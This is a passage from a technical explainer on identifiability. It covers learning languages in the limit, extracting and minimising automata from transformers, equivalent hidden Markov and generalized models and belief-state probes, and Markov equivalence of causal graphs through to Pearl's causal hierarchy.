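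Gold's result differs from the equivalences above in three ways. First, the learner has to identify only the right set of strings, not their trees. Second, the strings may arrive in any order, including one chosen to mislead the learner. Third, the rival languages do differ in their data, since the stream for one of them eventually contains strings that the others lack. But the learner can never be sure that a longer string won't appear.

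Random sampling removes much of this difficulty, because the absence of a string becomes evidence. If *aaa* had a probability of 1/8, the chance that a thousand independent samples would all miss it would be about 1 in 10⁵⁸. But the left-branching and right-branching grammars generate strings with the same distribution, so even infinitely many samples would give no evidence for one over the other.

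Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as a precise form of the argument that children must have innate knowledge of language, since nobody systematically tells them which sentences are ungrammatical. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what the theorem shows. The success of language models has revived the question, and in 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan answered part of it by changing the task. Their learner has to produce new strings that belong to the language, without having to identify it. They proved that this is possible in the limit for any countable family of infinite languages.

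A learner can need an enormous number of examples. Arenas and colleagues show that no algorithm can take two context-free grammars with infinite languages and compute how many examples are enough for a learner to generate correctly from either. If the two languages share a finite number of strings, a learner that has seen exactly those strings can't name another string that is certain to be correct. The proof uses pairs of grammars that share 2ᵗ strings if a given computer program halts after t steps, so an algorithm that computed a sufficient number of examples for every pair would solve the halting problem.

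Generating correct strings also requires less knowledge than identifying the grammar. A learner that starts with *a* and adds one *a* each time will always produce correct new strings, whichever of the three grammars generated its data.

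## Hidden-state machines and their simplest equivalent forms

When many generators fit the same data, an extractor still has a well-defined target if one of them is simpler than all the others. Context-free grammars don't always have a unique simplest form, because the left-branching and right-branching grammars for strings of *a*'s, for example, are equally small. Deterministic finite automata do have one. Hidden Markov models (HMMs) don't, but they belong to a wider family in which the smallest equivalent model is unique up to a choice of coordinates.

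### Minimising an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. The sets of strings that DFAs accept are the regular languages.

Here is an automaton that counts the 1s in a string and starts again after every fourth:

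| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | q₀ | q₁ | no |
| q₁ | q₁ | q₂ | yes |
| q₂ | q₂ | q₃ | no |
| q₃ | q₃ | q₀ | yes |

The four-state automaton accepts exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s. To minimise it, we first put the accepting states in one group, {q₁, q₃}, and the rest in another, {q₀, q₂}. We then split a group if some symbol sends two of its members to different groups. Here a 0 leaves every state where it is, and a 1 sends both members of each group to the other group, so neither group splits. Each group becomes a single state, giving a two-state automaton that tracks only whether the number of 1s is odd.

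If q₁ were the only accepting state, recognizing the language would require all four states. A 1 leads from q₀ to q₁, but from q₂ and q₃ to non-accepting states, so q₀ would split from q₂ and q₃. Those two would then split from each other, because a 1 leads from q₂ to q₃ but from q₃ to q₀.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that this procedure has only one possible result. Two strings are equivalent if every continuation puts both or neither in the language. For the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, 1 is equivalent to 111 but not to 11. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when this relation has finitely many classes, and the smallest DFA has one state for each class. The classes depend only on the language, so any two smallest DFAs for it are identical up to renaming of states.

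Recovery up to the minimal automaton is therefore well defined. No set of strings can distinguish q₁ from q₃, so merging them is not an extraction error. An experimenter who planted the four-state counter should minimise it before comparing it with the extractor's output.

The theorem requires the automaton to be deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states for one symbol, and some regular languages have several smallest nondeterministic automata that are not renamings of each other.

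### Extracting automata from transformers

Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, trained eight-layer transformers on 11 regular languages and extracted an automaton from each network's outputs, without using its activations. The minimal automata for these languages have between 2 and 86 states. The languages include Parity, which is the set of strings with an odd number of 1s, and four languages of balanced brackets with limited nesting depth.

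By Gold's theorem, no learner can identify every regular language from its strings alone. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore label every point in a string with whether the string could end there and which next symbols could still lead to a complete string. They prove that any two different minimal DFAs give different labels on at least one string of the target language. A language model can supply these labels, with a symbol counted as possible if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff.

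Their extractor extends L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. It keeps a list of strings that stand for states and a list of test continuations. It adds a state only when the continuations distinguish a new string from every string already on the list, which is the Myhill–Nerode criterion for distinct states. The algorithm then checks its automaton against strings sampled from the network and adds a new state and a new test for any disagreement.

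With 100 sampled strings, the algorithm found the correct number of states (8, 32 and 41) for the three smaller bracket languages in all ten runs. With 1,000 strings, it also found all 86 states of the largest. On Parity, it returned an automaton with 26 states instead of 2. The algorithm had separated those states by real differences in the network's output, so the extra ones describe the network's errors. All 1,000 strings sampled from that network correctly had an odd number of 1s. But comparing the 26-state automaton with the correct one gave 1,000 strings that the network was likely to get wrong, and it got 987 of them wrong.

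They also prompted two of Meta's language models to generate repetitions of *10*, a language whose minimal automaton has three states. The automaton extracted from the 7-billion-parameter model had three states, and the one from the 1-billion-parameter model had ten. The method becomes very slow on poorly trained networks, whose automata can have thousands of states, and some runs had not finished after a day.

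Researchers have also looked for automaton states in activations. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes training transformers on three regular languages and using linear probes to look for the automaton's state. The transformers predicted valid next symbols perfectly for two of the languages but reached at most 98.3% on the third, and this shortfall was easier to see in the activations. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Vafa and colleagues studied much larger automata, for board games and city maps, and found that transformers do not reconstruct the planted automaton.

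A transformer can also have a minimal machine of its own, whatever its training data. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that each transformer in a certain class has a unique reduced Mealy machine (an automaton that produces an output at every step), up to renaming.

All these results concern which strings are possible. Bhattamishra and colleagues' cutoff discards the probabilities, so two planted machines that allow the same strings with different probabilities would produce the same automaton.

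### Many hidden Markov models for one process

An HMM moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. For example, suppose a process has two tokens, *a* and *b*. It starts with either one with equal probability, then repeats the last token with probability 3/4 at each step. The three HMMs below all produce this process. Each has two states, starts in either with equal probability, and stays the same if states 1 and 2 are swapped along with tokens *a* and *b*.

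| HMM | Probability that state 1 emits *a* | Probability of moving to state 1 after *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | 1 | 3/4 |
| Intermediate | 7/8 | 5/6 |
| Look-back | 3/4 | 1 |

The hidden state determines the next token in the look-ahead machine and records the last token in the look-back machine. In the intermediate machine, the probability of a second *a* after the first is 5/6 × 7/8 + 1/6 × 1/8 = 3/4, which matches the process. A continuum of other machines lies between the look-ahead and look-back machines. All of these machines have two states, and no one-state HMM can produce the process, so choosing the smallest HMM doesn't identify which machine the experimenters planted.

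Restricting the family can restore uniqueness. The look-back machine is the only one in which the current state and the emitted token determine the next state. This property, called unifilarity, is the counterpart of determinism in automata. But many processes that a small HMM can generate, including the Mess3 process described below, have no finite unifilar HMM.

### A wider family and a change of basis

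Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, study generalized hidden Markov models (GHMMs). A GHMM has a starting row vector η, a square matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for each token x, and a column vector **1**, which in an HMM consists of ones. The probability of a string is

P(x₁x₂…x_L) = η T⁽ˣ¹⁾ T⁽ˣ²⁾ … T⁽ˣᴸ⁾ **1**.

In an HMM, the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. A GHMM may have negative entries in its vectors and matrices, as long as every string has a non-negative probability and the probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to 1.

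Now take any invertible matrix S. Replace η by ηS⁻¹, each T⁽ˣ⁾ by S T⁽ˣ⁾ S⁻¹, and **1** by S**1**. In the product, every S⁻¹ stands next to an S and cancels, so no string changes its probability. For the look-ahead machine, with the choice of S shown here, the change looks like this:

```
Look-ahead machine:

T(a) = [ 3/4   1/4 ]      T(b) = [  0     0  ]
       [  0     0  ]             [ 1/4   3/4 ]

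S    = [ 5/8   3/8 ]
       [ 3/8   5/8 ]

After the change of basis:

T(a) = [ 15/16  -5/16 ]   T(b) = [ -3/16   9/16 ]
       [  9/16  -3/16 ]          [ -5/16  15/16 ]
```

Each row of S sums to 1, so **1** still consists of ones, and η is (1/2, 1/2) in both versions. The string *aab* shows that the totals agree at every step:

| String so far | Vector, look-ahead | Vector, new basis | Sum of entries in either |
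|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| *a* | (3/8, 1/8) | (3/4, −1/4) | 1/2 |
| *aa* | (9/32, 3/32) | (9/16, −3/16) | 3/8 |
| *aab* | (3/128, 9/128) | (−3/64, 9/64) | 3/32 |

Because the new version has negative entries, it is not an HMM, and its "states" have no probabilities. Other choices of S turn the look-ahead machine into the intermediate or the look-back machine, both of which are HMMs.

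### How small a model can be

In 1957, Blackwell and Koopmans asked when two such models produce the same process. D. R. Upper answered the question for HMMs and GHMMs in a 1997 thesis, and Riechers and Elliott extend the answer to models with a quantum memory.

The size of the smallest GHMM for a process is the number of linearly independent rows in a table of probabilities. The table has a row for each possible history and a column for each possible future, and each cell contains the probability of that future given that history. For the process that repeats tokens, with the columns "anything" and "*a* next", the rows for the histories *a* and *b* are (1, 3/4) and (1, 1/4). These rows are independent, and only the last token matters, so the smallest GHMM has two dimensions. The Myhill–Nerode theorem uses a similar table with yes or no in each cell, but there the size of the smallest deterministic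 automaton is the number of different rows.

Two GHMMs with at most n dimensions are equivalent if they assign the same probability to every string of length 2n − 1, so strings of three tokens are enough to compare the two-state machines above. For quantum models, n is replaced by d², where d is the dimension of the quantum memory, so strings of seven tokens are enough for a single qubit (d = 2).

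The d² arises because a quantum model with a d-dimensional memory can be rewritten as a GHMM with at most d² dimensions. So if the smallest GHMM of a process has n dimensions, any quantum model of it needs a memory of dimension at least √n. Riechers and Elliott give an example where this bound is exact, a process with four hidden states that a single qubit can generate. In another of their examples, the smallest HMM, quantum model and GHMM all have size four.

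The smallest GHMMs of a given process differ only by a change of basis. Riechers and Elliott choose a standard basis with an algorithm that works through the possible strings in order. The result is unique only for a given token order, so a "canonical" model partly reflects a convention.

### Belief states inside networks

A belief state is the distribution over hidden states given the text so far. In the look-ahead machine, it is (3/4, 1/4) after an *a*. For a GHMM, the corresponding vector can have negative entries, but it still determines the probability of every possible continuation.

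Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested whether networks trained to predict the next token contain these vectors. Three of their processes need increasingly general models:

- **Mess3** has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step the machine stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the others with probability 0.075. Its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle.
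- **Bloch Walk** has four tokens. One qubit can generate it, but no HMM with finitely many states can. Its belief states lie in a disc.
- **Moon** has three tokens and a GHMM with three dimensions. Neither a finite HMM nor a finite quantum memory can generate it, so the researchers call it post-quantum. Its belief states lie on curves.

They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on these processes and on a fourth, quantum one. Each network had four layers of 64 units and read sequences of eight tokens. For every possible sequence, they collected the activations of all layers at the last token. They then used least squares, with each sequence weighted by its probability, to fit one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from activations to belief states.

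One comparison used networks with random weights. The other replaced the true belief states with those of a classical approximation in which the next token depends only on the last three tokens. For Bloch Walk, this approximation has 4³ = 64 states, to match the width of the networks.

Trained networks fitted the true belief states closely and untrained ones did not. On Bloch Walk, the error fell by more than 80% from its untrained level within the first 20 to 40 passes of training, while the fit to the classical approximation stayed poor throughout. The researchers also compared the angles between pairs of belief states with the angles between the fitted versions. For transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, the share of variance explained (R²) was:

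| Process | Smallest generator's beliefs | Three-token approximation's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

In the classical comparison, many belief states of the three-token approximation are either identical or at right angles to each other, so the approximation resembles a lookup table for recent tokens. Its poor fit is evidence against such a table, but the experiment did not test finite HMMs that approximate these processes in other ways.

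### What "quantum" means on ordinary hardware

No quantum physics takes place in these networks. The training data are ordinary random sequences, and "quantum" describes the smallest kind of memory that could generate them. Three real numbers describe the state of a qubit, and Bloch Walk uses only two of them, b_x and b_z. With the parameters in the experiment, the next token has probability

P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069 b_z,  P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069 b_z,  P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069 b_x,  P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069 b_x.

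After a 0, the new b_z is (0.069 + 0.25 b_z) / P(0) and the new b_x is −0.24 b_x / P(0). Both take only basic arithmetic to compute. An HMM would need infinitely many states because its memory must always be in one of a set of discrete states, whereas a network's activations are effectively continuous.

Riechers and colleagues point out that this gives no general substitute for a quantum computer, because the number of dimensions a network needs grows exponentially with the number of qubits. They estimate that imitating the 4,000 or so qubits needed to break RSA encryption would take at least 2⁴⁰⁰¹ − 2 neurons.

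### Networks with a smaller model than the planted one

A network can therefore predict perfectly with a representation that has fewer dimensions than the planted machine has states. Suppose the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3 lie on a ring, and each new token either repeats the last one or is the next one around the ring, with equal chance. The obvious machine has four states, one for each possible last token:

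| Last token | 0 next | 1 next | 2 next | 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Any HMM for the ring needs at least one state per token. After each token, the machine must sometimes be in a state that can emit that token again. Two different tokens can't share such a state, because each could then directly follow the other, and the ring never allows both orders.

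But the rows for 0 and 2 have the same average as the rows for 1 and 3, which is 1/4 for every token. Only three rows are independent, so the smallest GHMM has three dimensions. Its four belief vectors are the corners of a square, while the beliefs of the four-state HMM are the corners of a tetrahedron. No affine map turns a square into a tetrahedron. If a network's activations held only the square, the best linear probe for the planted states would reach an R² of 2/3. It would still pick the right state every time, because the fitted value for the true state is 3/4 and the others are at most 1/4. Someone who measured only classification accuracy could therefore conclude that the network represents the full planted machine. In practice the network also receives the last token as input, so its activations may well hold more than the square.

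### What an affine fit cannot single out

Even a perfect affine fit does not identify the planted machine's own states, because a change of basis is also an affine map of the belief states. Riechers and colleagues state that the geometry of beliefs is unique only up to a linear transformation.

Mess3 shows that this matters for HMMs as well as for GHMMs with negative entries. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the beliefs about its three states, and define new beliefs

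qᵢ = (pᵢ + 0.05) / 1.15.

These also sum to 1, and working through the matrices shows that they are the beliefs of another three-state HMM, with no negative entries, that produces exactly the same process. The next token after state 1 is *a* with probability 0.77 in the planted machine and 0.84 in the new one. Any constant from 0 to 0.06 can replace 0.05 if the denominator changes to match, so there is a continuum of such machines. A probe fits all of them equally well, since shifting and rescaling its predictions for p gives its predictions for q. The triangle in plots of Mess3 activations has its corners at the planted states because the researchers chose those coordinates as the target of the fit.

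The fit does carry information about the process, since the belief states of a process with different predictions would usually have a different shape. How much of that shape comes from training varies between experiments. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on four-state HMMs, and probes for belief states worked about as well on untrained transformers as on trained ones. When the tokens gave clear evidence about the hidden state, the probes' average divergence from the exact beliefs was 0.029 for trained networks and 0.032 for untrained ones. With weaker evidence, it was 0.025 for both. A probe that used only the last four tokens did at least as well. Recent tokens probably carry most of the useful information because the hidden state in these HMMs changes often, and an untrained network still passes recent tokens along.

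Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, compared networks trained on text with different planted transitions. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions. The active direction was the hidden state, and it moved between neighbours on a ring. A transformer trained on this text represented the exact beliefs about the hidden state with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the state could jump to any other, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit did not require learning the planted transitions. A more specific test separated the two networks. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and measured how well a circle fitted the averages under all 2,520 possible orders of the states. The planted order fitted best for the network trained on the ring and ranked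 near the middle for the control.

For models trained on natural text, there is no known hidden-state machine to check results against. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) found 13 groups of features in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B that might form triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, because features can fill out such a shape even if positions within it add nothing to the model's predictions.

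### One large machine or several small ones

The smallest GHMM is the smallest *linear* description of a process, but a network can use a more compact nonlinear one. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side and combined their five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing in the token to show that it has five parts.

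This generator can be described as a single machine or as five. Each process has three dimensions, so the single machine has 3⁵ = 243, and its belief vectors vary in 242 of them because they are normalised. Tracking the five processes separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, two for each normalised belief vector. Both descriptions give every string the same probability, and multiplying the five separate beliefs gives the joint belief. But multiplication is not affine, so a linear fit to the joint beliefs could fail even if the network tracked all five processes perfectly.

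After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. The predicted number is 10 if the transformer represents the five processes separately and 135 if it represents them jointly. The subspaces for the five processes were also nearly perpendicular. Larger transformers with room for the full joint representation gave similar results. Recurrent networks showed this pattern only partly, and their dimensions became less clear-cut as their width grew.

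Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens at random. This makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so tracking them separately loses information. The transformers still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed near that number, and with more noise they later used more dimensions and predicted better. An extractor applied early in training would have found five independent processes, even though the best predictions required tracking them jointly.

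## Causal graphs that fit the same observations

An extractor that finds two equivalent automata can return the smaller one. Size doesn't distinguish the causal graphs X → Y and Y → X, because each has one arrow and three free probabilities.

Suppose X and Y each take the value 0 or 1, and the experimenters plant X → Y. X is 1 with probability 0.4. Y is 1 with probability 0.75 when X is 1, and with probability 0.25 when X is 0. Multiplying gives the joint table:

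| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| X = 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

We can refit the table as Y → X by reading it by columns. Y is 1 with probability 0.45. X is 1 with probability 0.30 / 0.45 = 2/3 when Y is 1, and with probability 0.10 / 0.55 = 2/11 when Y is 0. Multiplying the probability of each Y value by the probability of each X value given that Y gives the same four entries, and this works for any joint table of two variables.

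As with the irrigated fields, the graphs give different results under intervention. Setting Y to 1 from outside, written do(Y=1), cuts any arrow into Y. Under X → Y this removes the only arrow, so P(X=1 | do(Y=1)) stays at 0.4. Under Y → X the arrow remains, so X still depends on Y and the probability is 2/3. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (*Position*, 2025) point out that a modeller can choose freely between such graphs when they only describe observations, but has to choose carefully once the graph also defines what interventions do.

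### Chains, forks and colliders

With three variables, some arrows do leave a trace. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, compare four graphs:

```
Chain             A → B → C
Reversed chain    A ← B ← C
Fork              A ← B → C
Collider          A → B ← C
```

In both chains and in the fork, A and C are independent given B, so once we know B, A carries no further information about C. If we don't know B, A and C are usually dependent. These three graphs can produce exactly the same distributions. For example, the chain's formula P(a) P(b|a) P(c|b) equals the fork's formula P(b) P(a|b) P(c|b) because P(a) P(b|a) = P(b) P(a|b).

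The collider has the opposite pattern. Let A and C be two coin flips, and let B be a bell that rings if at least one coin shows heads. The coins are independent, but if the bell has rung and A shows tails, C must show heads. So A and C are dependent given B.

### When two graphs are equivalent

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow connects them in either direction. An unshielded collider is a pattern A → B ← C in which A and C are not adjacent. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders.

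The proof uses a rule for reading independences off a graph. A path between two variables is open, given a set of known variables, if every collider on the path is in the set or has a descendant in it, and no other intermediate variable on the path is in the set. If no path is open, the two variables are independent given the set.

Under this rule, two variables are adjacent exactly when they remain dependent no matter which other variables we condition on. An arrow between two variables is a path with no variables in between, so no set can block it. If two variables are not adjacent, the set of all their direct causes blocks every path between them.

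Unshielded colliders can also be identified from the observations. Suppose that B is adjacent to both A and C, which are not adjacent to each other. If B is a collider between them, knowing B opens the path, so every set that makes A and C independent must exclude B. Otherwise, the path is open until B is known, so every such set must include B.

Equivalent graphs must therefore share both features. Conversely, Verma and Pearl show that if two graphs share these features, every open path in one has a corresponding open path in the other.

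A collider between adjacent variables leaves no such trace. If A, B and C are all adjacent, all six acyclic ways of drawing the arrows are equivalent, because any distribution over three variables can be factorised in any order.

The theorem concerns independences, but for graphs without hidden variables it also settles which distributions are possible. If the probability tables can take any values, two Markov equivalent graphs can produce exactly the same distributions. A rule due to David Chickering shows how to convert the tables. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) state the rule in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*. A single arrow V → W can be reversed without leaving the class exactly when the other direct causes of W are the same as the direct causes of V. The new tables come from repeating the two-variable calculation for each combination of values of the shared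 causes. Chickering also proved that a series of such reversals leads from any graph in a class to any other.

### One graph for the whole class

Here is a causal graph with five variables:

```
altitude → rainfall → soil moisture ← irrigation
                            ↓
                         harvest
```

Verma and Pearl give a procedure for recovering the parts of a causal graph that the independences determine. For each of the ten pairs of variables, it searches for a set of other variables that makes the two independent when conditioned on. Rainfall and irrigation are independent without conditioning on anything, as are altitude and irrigation. Altitude and soil moisture are independent given rainfall. Harvest is independent of altitude, rainfall and irrigation given soil moisture. No set works for the other four pairs, so those pairs are adjacent in the graph.

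The next step is to find the colliders. Rainfall and irrigation are both adjacent to soil moisture, and they are independent when soil moisture is unknown. Soil moisture must therefore be a collider, with one arrow from rainfall and one from irrigation.

The last step directs each remaining connection that can point only one way. An arrow from harvest to soil moisture would create a new collider with rainfall, but rainfall and harvest are independent only when soil moisture is known, so the arrow must run from soil moisture to harvest. In other graphs, one direction may be impossible because it would complete a cycle.

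Altitude and rainfall remain. An arrow in either direction creates no new collider and no cycle, so the result has one undirected line:

```
altitude — rainfall → soil moisture ← irrigation
                            ↓
                         harvest
```

This is a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG), or essential graph. It connects the same pairs of variables as every graph in the class, and has an arrow only where the direction is the same in all of them. Two of the 2⁴ = 16 ways to direct the four connections belong to this class.

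Anyone who knows what altitude and rainfall are would choose altitude → rainfall, but that choice relies on knowledge of geography. If the variables were arbitrary tokens, as in most testbeds, they would have no reason to prefer that direction.

If nobody had recorded irrigation, the other four variables would form a chain with no colliders. Any of the four could be the starting point, so the class would have four members and its CPDAG would have no arrows.

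### How large the classes are

Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, generated every causal graph with up to ten variables and sorted the graphs into classes. The ten-variable case took nearly 2,253 hours of computer time. Their counts give these figures:

| Variables | Graphs | Classes | Mean graphs per class | Graphs alone in their class |
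|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | 2.3 | 16% |
| 4 | 543 | 185 | 2.9 | 11% |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 | 3.3 | 9% |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 | 7% |

Someone who plants a ten-variable graph chosen uniformly at random has only about a 7% chance of picking one that is alone in its class. About 27.5% of the ten-variable classes have a single member, but larger classes contain more of the graphs.

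The average number of graphs per Markov equivalence class levels off as graphs grow. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, proved that the ratio of classes to graphs approaches a positive constant, estimated by simulation at about 1 in 3.94. They also proved that the expected size of a random graph's class stays below a fixed bound, however many variables there are. Individual classes can still be enormous. If a graph has ten variables, all adjacent to each other, its class has 10! = 3,628,800 members.

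These averages describe dense graphs, because most possible graphs are dense. The typical ten-variable class in Gillispie and Perlman's count has about 25 of the 45 possible connections. Researchers usually plant sparser graphs, which belong to much larger classes. Jahn and colleagues proved that if the average number of connections per variable stays fixed, the expected class size grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

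The proof uses pairs of variables in which the first has no causes and is the only cause of the second. By Chickering's rule, the arrow between them is reversible. If the graph has k of these pairs and no variable belongs to two of them, each arrow can be reversed independently of the others, so the class has at least 2ᵏ members. Sparse graphs contain many such pairs.

Causal graphs that fit the same observations may differ in the direction of only a small share of their connections. *Reversible MCMC on Markov equivalence classes of sparse directed acyclic graphs* (He, Jia and Yu, 2013) sampled classes of such graphs with 100 to 1,000 variables, capping the number of connections at 1.2, 1.5 or 3 times the number of variables. In the median class, about 8%, 5% and 2% of connections, respectively, had no fixed direction.

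Even a small share of undirected connections can leave many possible graphs. With 1,000 variables and at most 1,500 connections, the undirected connections typically formed about 40 separate groups. Each group can be oriented in at least two ways, so a class with 40 groups has at least 2⁴⁰ members, or about a trillion. An extractor could direct 95% of the connections correctly and still have almost no chance of returning the exact graph. He and colleagues counted each class once, whatever its size. A graph chosen at random is more likely to come from a large class, so its undirected share would tend to be higher.

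### Faithfulness

A graph with every possible arrow can fit any distribution. For example, if X and Y are independent, the graph X → Y still fits, with Y having the same probabilities for each value of X. The recovery procedure avoids such unnecessary arrows by assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain only the independences that the graph implies.

Exact cancellation can break this assumption. Suppose each unit of fertiliser adds 6 kg to a harvest directly but also produces two extra weeds, and each weed costs 3 kg. The two effects cancel, so fertiliser and harvest are independent, although the true graph has an arrow between them:

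```
True graph:             fertiliser → weeds → harvest,  fertiliser → harvest
What the method finds:  fertiliser → weeds ← harvest
```

In the data, fertiliser and harvest are independent, but they become dependent given the number of weeds. The procedure therefore classifies weeds as a collider and infers that harvests cause weeds.

The cancellation requires 6 to equal 2 × 3 exactly. Verma and Pearl cite a proof by Peter Spirtes and colleagues that, under reasonable assumptions, such coincidences have measure zero. With finite data, near-cancellations are also a problem, because a weak dependence is hard to distinguish from independence. The number of samples needed for a reliable test grows exponentially with the number of variables in the conditioning set.

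Experimenters who write their own rules can easily violate faithfulness. Let A and B be fair coins, and let C be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of these variables are independent, so the recovery procedure would find no connections. Knowing that two of the variables determine the third would not reveal which one is the effect, because A is also 1 when exactly one of B and C is 1. The data fit A → C ← B, A → B ← C and B → A ← C equally well, although these graphs are not Markov equivalent.

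### Hidden common causes

So far, every common cause has been observed. If a common cause can be hidden, the table for X and Y has a third explanation. Suppose a hidden variable has four values with probabilities 0.30, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.45, and each value fixes one combination of X and Y. This reproduces the table with no arrow between X and Y. Setting Y then leaves P(X=1) at 0.4, and setting X leaves P(Y=1) at 0.45.

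In the five-variable example, hidden causes make two of the three directed arrows uncertain. A hidden variable that affects both rainfall and soil moisture could replace the arrow between them, provided that rainfall affects altitude rather than the reverse. A different hidden variable could replace the arrow from irrigation to soil moisture. But if a hidden variable linked soil moisture to harvest, rainfall and harvest would be dependent given soil moisture, and they are not. Soil moisture is therefore what Verma and Pearl call a genuine cause of harvest, meaning that it is a cause of harvest in every model consistent with the data.

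Hidden causes can even obscure which variables are adjacent. For example, suppose the chain A → B → C also has a hidden common cause of B and C. A and C are dependent through the chain when B is unknown, and they remain dependent when B is known because B is a collider between A and the hidden cause. Adding an arrow A → C would therefore change none of the independences. Jahn and colleagues use this pattern to prove that, for random graphs with hidden common causes, the logarithm of the expected class size grows at least as fast as the square of the number of variables.

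Fast Causal Inference, an established method for this setting, uses only conditional independences. Ng, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models*, note that the method's output is often too general and gives no information about how hidden variables affect each other.

Hidden variables can also constrain the observed distribution in ways that independences don't capture. Suppose that four measured variables each depend linearly on the same hidden cause, plus independent noise. No two of them are independent, even conditional on any of the others, so a graph with an arrow between every pair implies the same independences. But the hidden cause also forces their correlations to satisfy r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃, and the graph with all the arrows does not. So with hidden variables, Markov equivalent graphs need not be distributionally equivalent,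 and a method that uses only independences can miss distinctions that the data support. Ng and colleagues use such equations to recover structure among hidden variables in linear models, under further restrictions on the graph.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Markov equivalence shows how much observations determine under particular assumptions. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, ask what observations determine without those assumptions. They work with structural causal models, in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes and from unobserved, random background variables, which can affect several observed variables at once.

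Such a model answers questions at three layers, named after Judea Pearl, who first distinguished them:

- **Observation:** how likely is Y among cases where X happens to be 1?
- **Intervention:** how likely would Y be if someone set X to 1?
- **Counterfactuals:** in a case where X and Y were both 0, how likely would Y have been if X had been 1?

One of their examples shows how much the answers can differ. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which usually gives them high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure. About 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But 25% would survive if everyone received the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. Among untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have survived if treated.

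For a given model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model that gives the same answers as the given model at the lower layer also does so at the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem states that this almost never happens.

Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every model, without exception, there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions. If any of the variables depend on each other, the other model can have a single hidden cause that determines all of them, as in the third explanation of the X–Y table.

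If all the variables are independent, the rival needs a mechanism that operates only under intervention. Let U₁ and U₂ be hidden fair coins with values 0 and 1. X is 1 when they match, and Y normally copies U₁, so X and Y are independent. An extra rule makes Y equal 1 when X is 1, U₁ is 0 and U₂ is 1. That combination never occurs naturally, because X is 0 whenever the coins differ. If someone sets X to 1, the combination can occur, and the rule raises the probability that Y is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

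Interventions usually leave counterfactuals open in turn. Return to X → Y with its original probabilities, and consider two possible mechanisms:

| How Y responds to X | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 50% of cases | 75% of cases |
| Y is always 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Y is always 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Y is the opposite of X | 0% | 25% |

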